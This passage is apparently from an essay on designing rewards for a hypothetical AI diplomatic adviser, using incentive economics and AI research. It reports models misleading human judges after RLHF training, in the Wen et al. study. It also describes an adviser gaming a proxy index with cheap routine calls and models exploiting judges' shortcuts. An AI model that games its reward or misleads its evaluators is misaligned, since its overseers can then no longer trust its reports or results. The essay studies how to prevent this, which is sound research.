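In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on a judgment that has no such score, asking which of two proposals for safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

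Ten researchers scored the proposals, and at first they agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons, about what chance would produce. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement across all judgements did not rise, but it reached 68% among those the researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark also kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so the 77% figure measures agreement, not correctness. A ministry that asked several ambassadors whether trust had grown could expect similar difficulties.

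The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to reward a proposal for answering the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. An AI judge that saw an official's request for ways to improve relations this year might similarly prefer the answer that addressed it most directly and mark down advice to wait.

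Zvi reports in *AI #195*, a newsletter about AI, that once a shortcut is removed from the test, newer models score worse than older ones, especially OpenAI's models, and scores have fallen below chance. A judge choosing between proposals at random would score about 50%. A score reliably below that would mean that the model has standards of its own that conflict with the researchers'. Zvi also suggests this, calling it a possible difference in research philosophy.

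A judge that is right only 60% of the time can still be useful in training if the model can't exploit its errors. Human judges also make errors that models can exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were right. After training on human approval, the models were no more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

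Relying on ambassadors' judgement protects trust most directly, but it also creates the most opportunity for deception, because both the neighbour and the adviser can influence what an ambassador thinks. The designer can reduce the neighbour's influence by using judges who never deal with it, but those judges would also know less about it.

### Keeping the criteria secret or choosing them at random

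An old way to discourage gaming is to hide the criteria. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict what the examination would cover. They also describe how American law schools responded when the magazine *U.S. News* published the weights it used to rank them. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

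In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent finds one of two tasks slightly easier, and the employer doesn't know which. The employer can't get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks by announcing a linear pay rule, or even by offering a choice of several. Instead, it can announce two rules, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin after the work is done to decide which one applies.

Suppose the agent has ten hours, and the coin determines which task earns one point an hour while the other earns nothing. Putting all ten hours into one task earns either ten points or none. Splitting them evenly earns five points for certain. Both choices average five points, so an agent who dislikes risk will split the hours.

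Ederer and colleagues prove that an open rule is better if the agent has no private knowledge of this kind, if it isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer doesn't care much about balance. The second condition is a problem for an AI adviser, which is presumably indifferent to risk. If one goal were even slightly more convenient to work on, the adviser would put every hour into it.

The designer could build risk aversion into the reward, for example by taking the square root of the points. Ten hours on one task would then earn about 1.6 on average, while an even split would earn about 2.2. Over many rounds, the training responds only to these averages, so a designer who could check both goals every time would get the same result by openly rewarding the sum of the two square roots, without a secret coin flip.

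Chen and colleagues used another open formula that favours balance. They scored each method by the geometric mean of its progress on several tests, so the agents couldn't do well by neglecting one of them. With two tests, for example, progress of 90% and 10% has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero.

Random selection still saves money. Suppose an independent inquiry into how a recommendation affected trust takes 200 hours. If the designer investigates a random one in twenty recommendations and multiplies the result by twenty, the average reward stays the same and the average time falls to 10 hours per recommendation. The rewards become noisier, which slows training without changing what it reinforces.

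Randomly weighting goals works only if someone can check every goal, given enough resources. Engineers can stress-test a flood barrier, but perhaps no inquiry could establish what a foreign leader privately intends, and an inquiry into a secret understanding might expose it. If trust can't be measured, there is no score to multiply by its random weight.

Secrecy works better against outsiders. A neighbour that doesn't know whether the adviser is rewarded for withdrawals, payments or trade can't tell which to stage. It could still gradually work this out by watching what the adviser recommends, so the designer would have to change the criteria from time to time. But the ministry's own officials need to know what the adviser is rewarded for, or they can't allow for its bias.

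### An adviser that already favours trust

Chaigneau and Sahuguet's advice to hire a manager who cares more than the firm does about the poorly measured goal can be made exact. Let *a* be the share of the budget that goes to agreements, with the rest going to trust. If all the standard deviations and cost parameters in their model equal 1, the best manager is one who, without incentives, would choose

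*α* = *a*\* − (*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂)/4

where *a*\* is the firm's preferred share, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the correlations between measure and value for agreements and for trust. Suppose the ministry wants an even split, and the correlations are 0.9 and 0.1. It should choose an adviser that would give agreements only 30%.

| Adviser | Share for agreements without incentives | Reward rate, agreements | Reward rate, trust | Average share with incentives |
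|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the ministry | 50% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 63% |
| Favours trust | 30% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 50% |

Incentives pull both advisers towards agreements, but the second ends up with the balance between agreements and trust that the ministry wants. If the ministry later found a good measure of trust, it should replace this adviser with one less devoted to trust. Chaigneau and Sahuguet similarly predict that a company's culture should shift away from a goal once the company can measure it well.

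They also identify a case where this bias is unnecessary. If a measure shows exactly how the manager split the budget, the firm can reward the split it wants and hire someone who agrees with it. The ministry can record how officials spend their time, so it could reward the adviser for devoting enough hours to building trust, although hours spent in pointless meetings would count too.

A manager's values stay fixed in the model, but training changes an adviser's, so the adviser might need a head start. In the earlier example of visits and treaties, an adviser that is to finish training with visits in 50% of its answers would have to start with them in 60% at a training strength of 1, or 72% at a strength of 3. A penalty tends to preserve the original model's bias, which helps here because the designer put the bias there on purpose.

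It is uncertain whether developers can reliably give a model such a preference. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), Anthropic researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, although the training had them give advice rather than face dilemmas themselves. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. For the ministry, this suggests teaching the adviser why trust matters in many settings, rather than drilling it on examples of good diplomacy.

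In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might speak warmly of trust in conversation and still recommend the fisheries treaty when it reads a file of cables. It is also not known whether a preference would survive later training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and training on treaties would be reinforcement learning of that kind.

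A neighbour can pressure an adviser that favours trust, for instance by calling every refusal a betrayal, and may win some concessions this way. But as long as the reward depends on verifiable results, the neighbour's complaints don't enter the training, and the adviser will not earn more reward by making concessions for nothing in return.

### Early signs of a distant result

Some benefits are hard to verify only because they arrive late. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to estimate them sooner. Researchers use past data to learn how several early indicators together predict a long-run result. They then measure how a new programme changes those indicators and use the changes to predict its long-run effect. For a job-training programme in California, employment data from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the effect on employment over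 nine years.

The ministry might find that in past decades, neighbouring countries were more likely to settle later crises peacefully if they had answered its questions quickly, telephoned without being asked and given notice of military exercises. It could combine these signs into an index and reward the adviser for raising the index, without waiting for a crisis.

The method depends on the programme affecting the long-run result only through the indicators. For example, the index would miss the harm if a recommendation to set a harsh deadline left this year's telephone calls unchanged but created resentment that surfaced in the next crisis.

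An adviser rewarded for raising the index will also look for the easiest way to raise it. Suppose trust causes both telephone calls and peaceful settlements, and in the past every three extra calls a month were associated with 6 more units of long-run value. Building that much trust takes ten hours of officials' time, but scheduling three routine calls takes one hour. The adviser recommends the routine calls. The index implies a gain of 6 units, but the ministry gains nothing. The historical relationship was real, but it held because nobody was arranging calls to raise the index.

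The designer could re-estimate the relationship using data from after the adviser's arrival. But if the long-run result takes five years to appear and the designer retrains the adviser every three months, the adviser will go through twenty rounds of training before the first correction.

An index can withstand some optimisation. As Chen and colleagues' agents raised their scores on the public tests, the models also did better in simulated audits that the agents weren't optimising. When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. An index should therefore stay useful for longer if it combines several indicators that are hard to raise by the same trick. Chen and colleagues could run an audit immediately to check whether their tests still predicted anything, but the ministry can't do this when the crisis is five years away. Chen and colleagues leave the problem of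 finding quick measures that reliably predict slow results to future research.

The neighbour can produce many early signs of friendship as easily as compliments. If it learns that quick replies and friendly calls raise the index, it can supply them whenever the adviser recommends a concession. Notice of military exercises is harder to fake because it gives up surprise. The designer could keep only indicators that are hard to fake, but there may be too few to predict how much the neighbour trusts the ministry.
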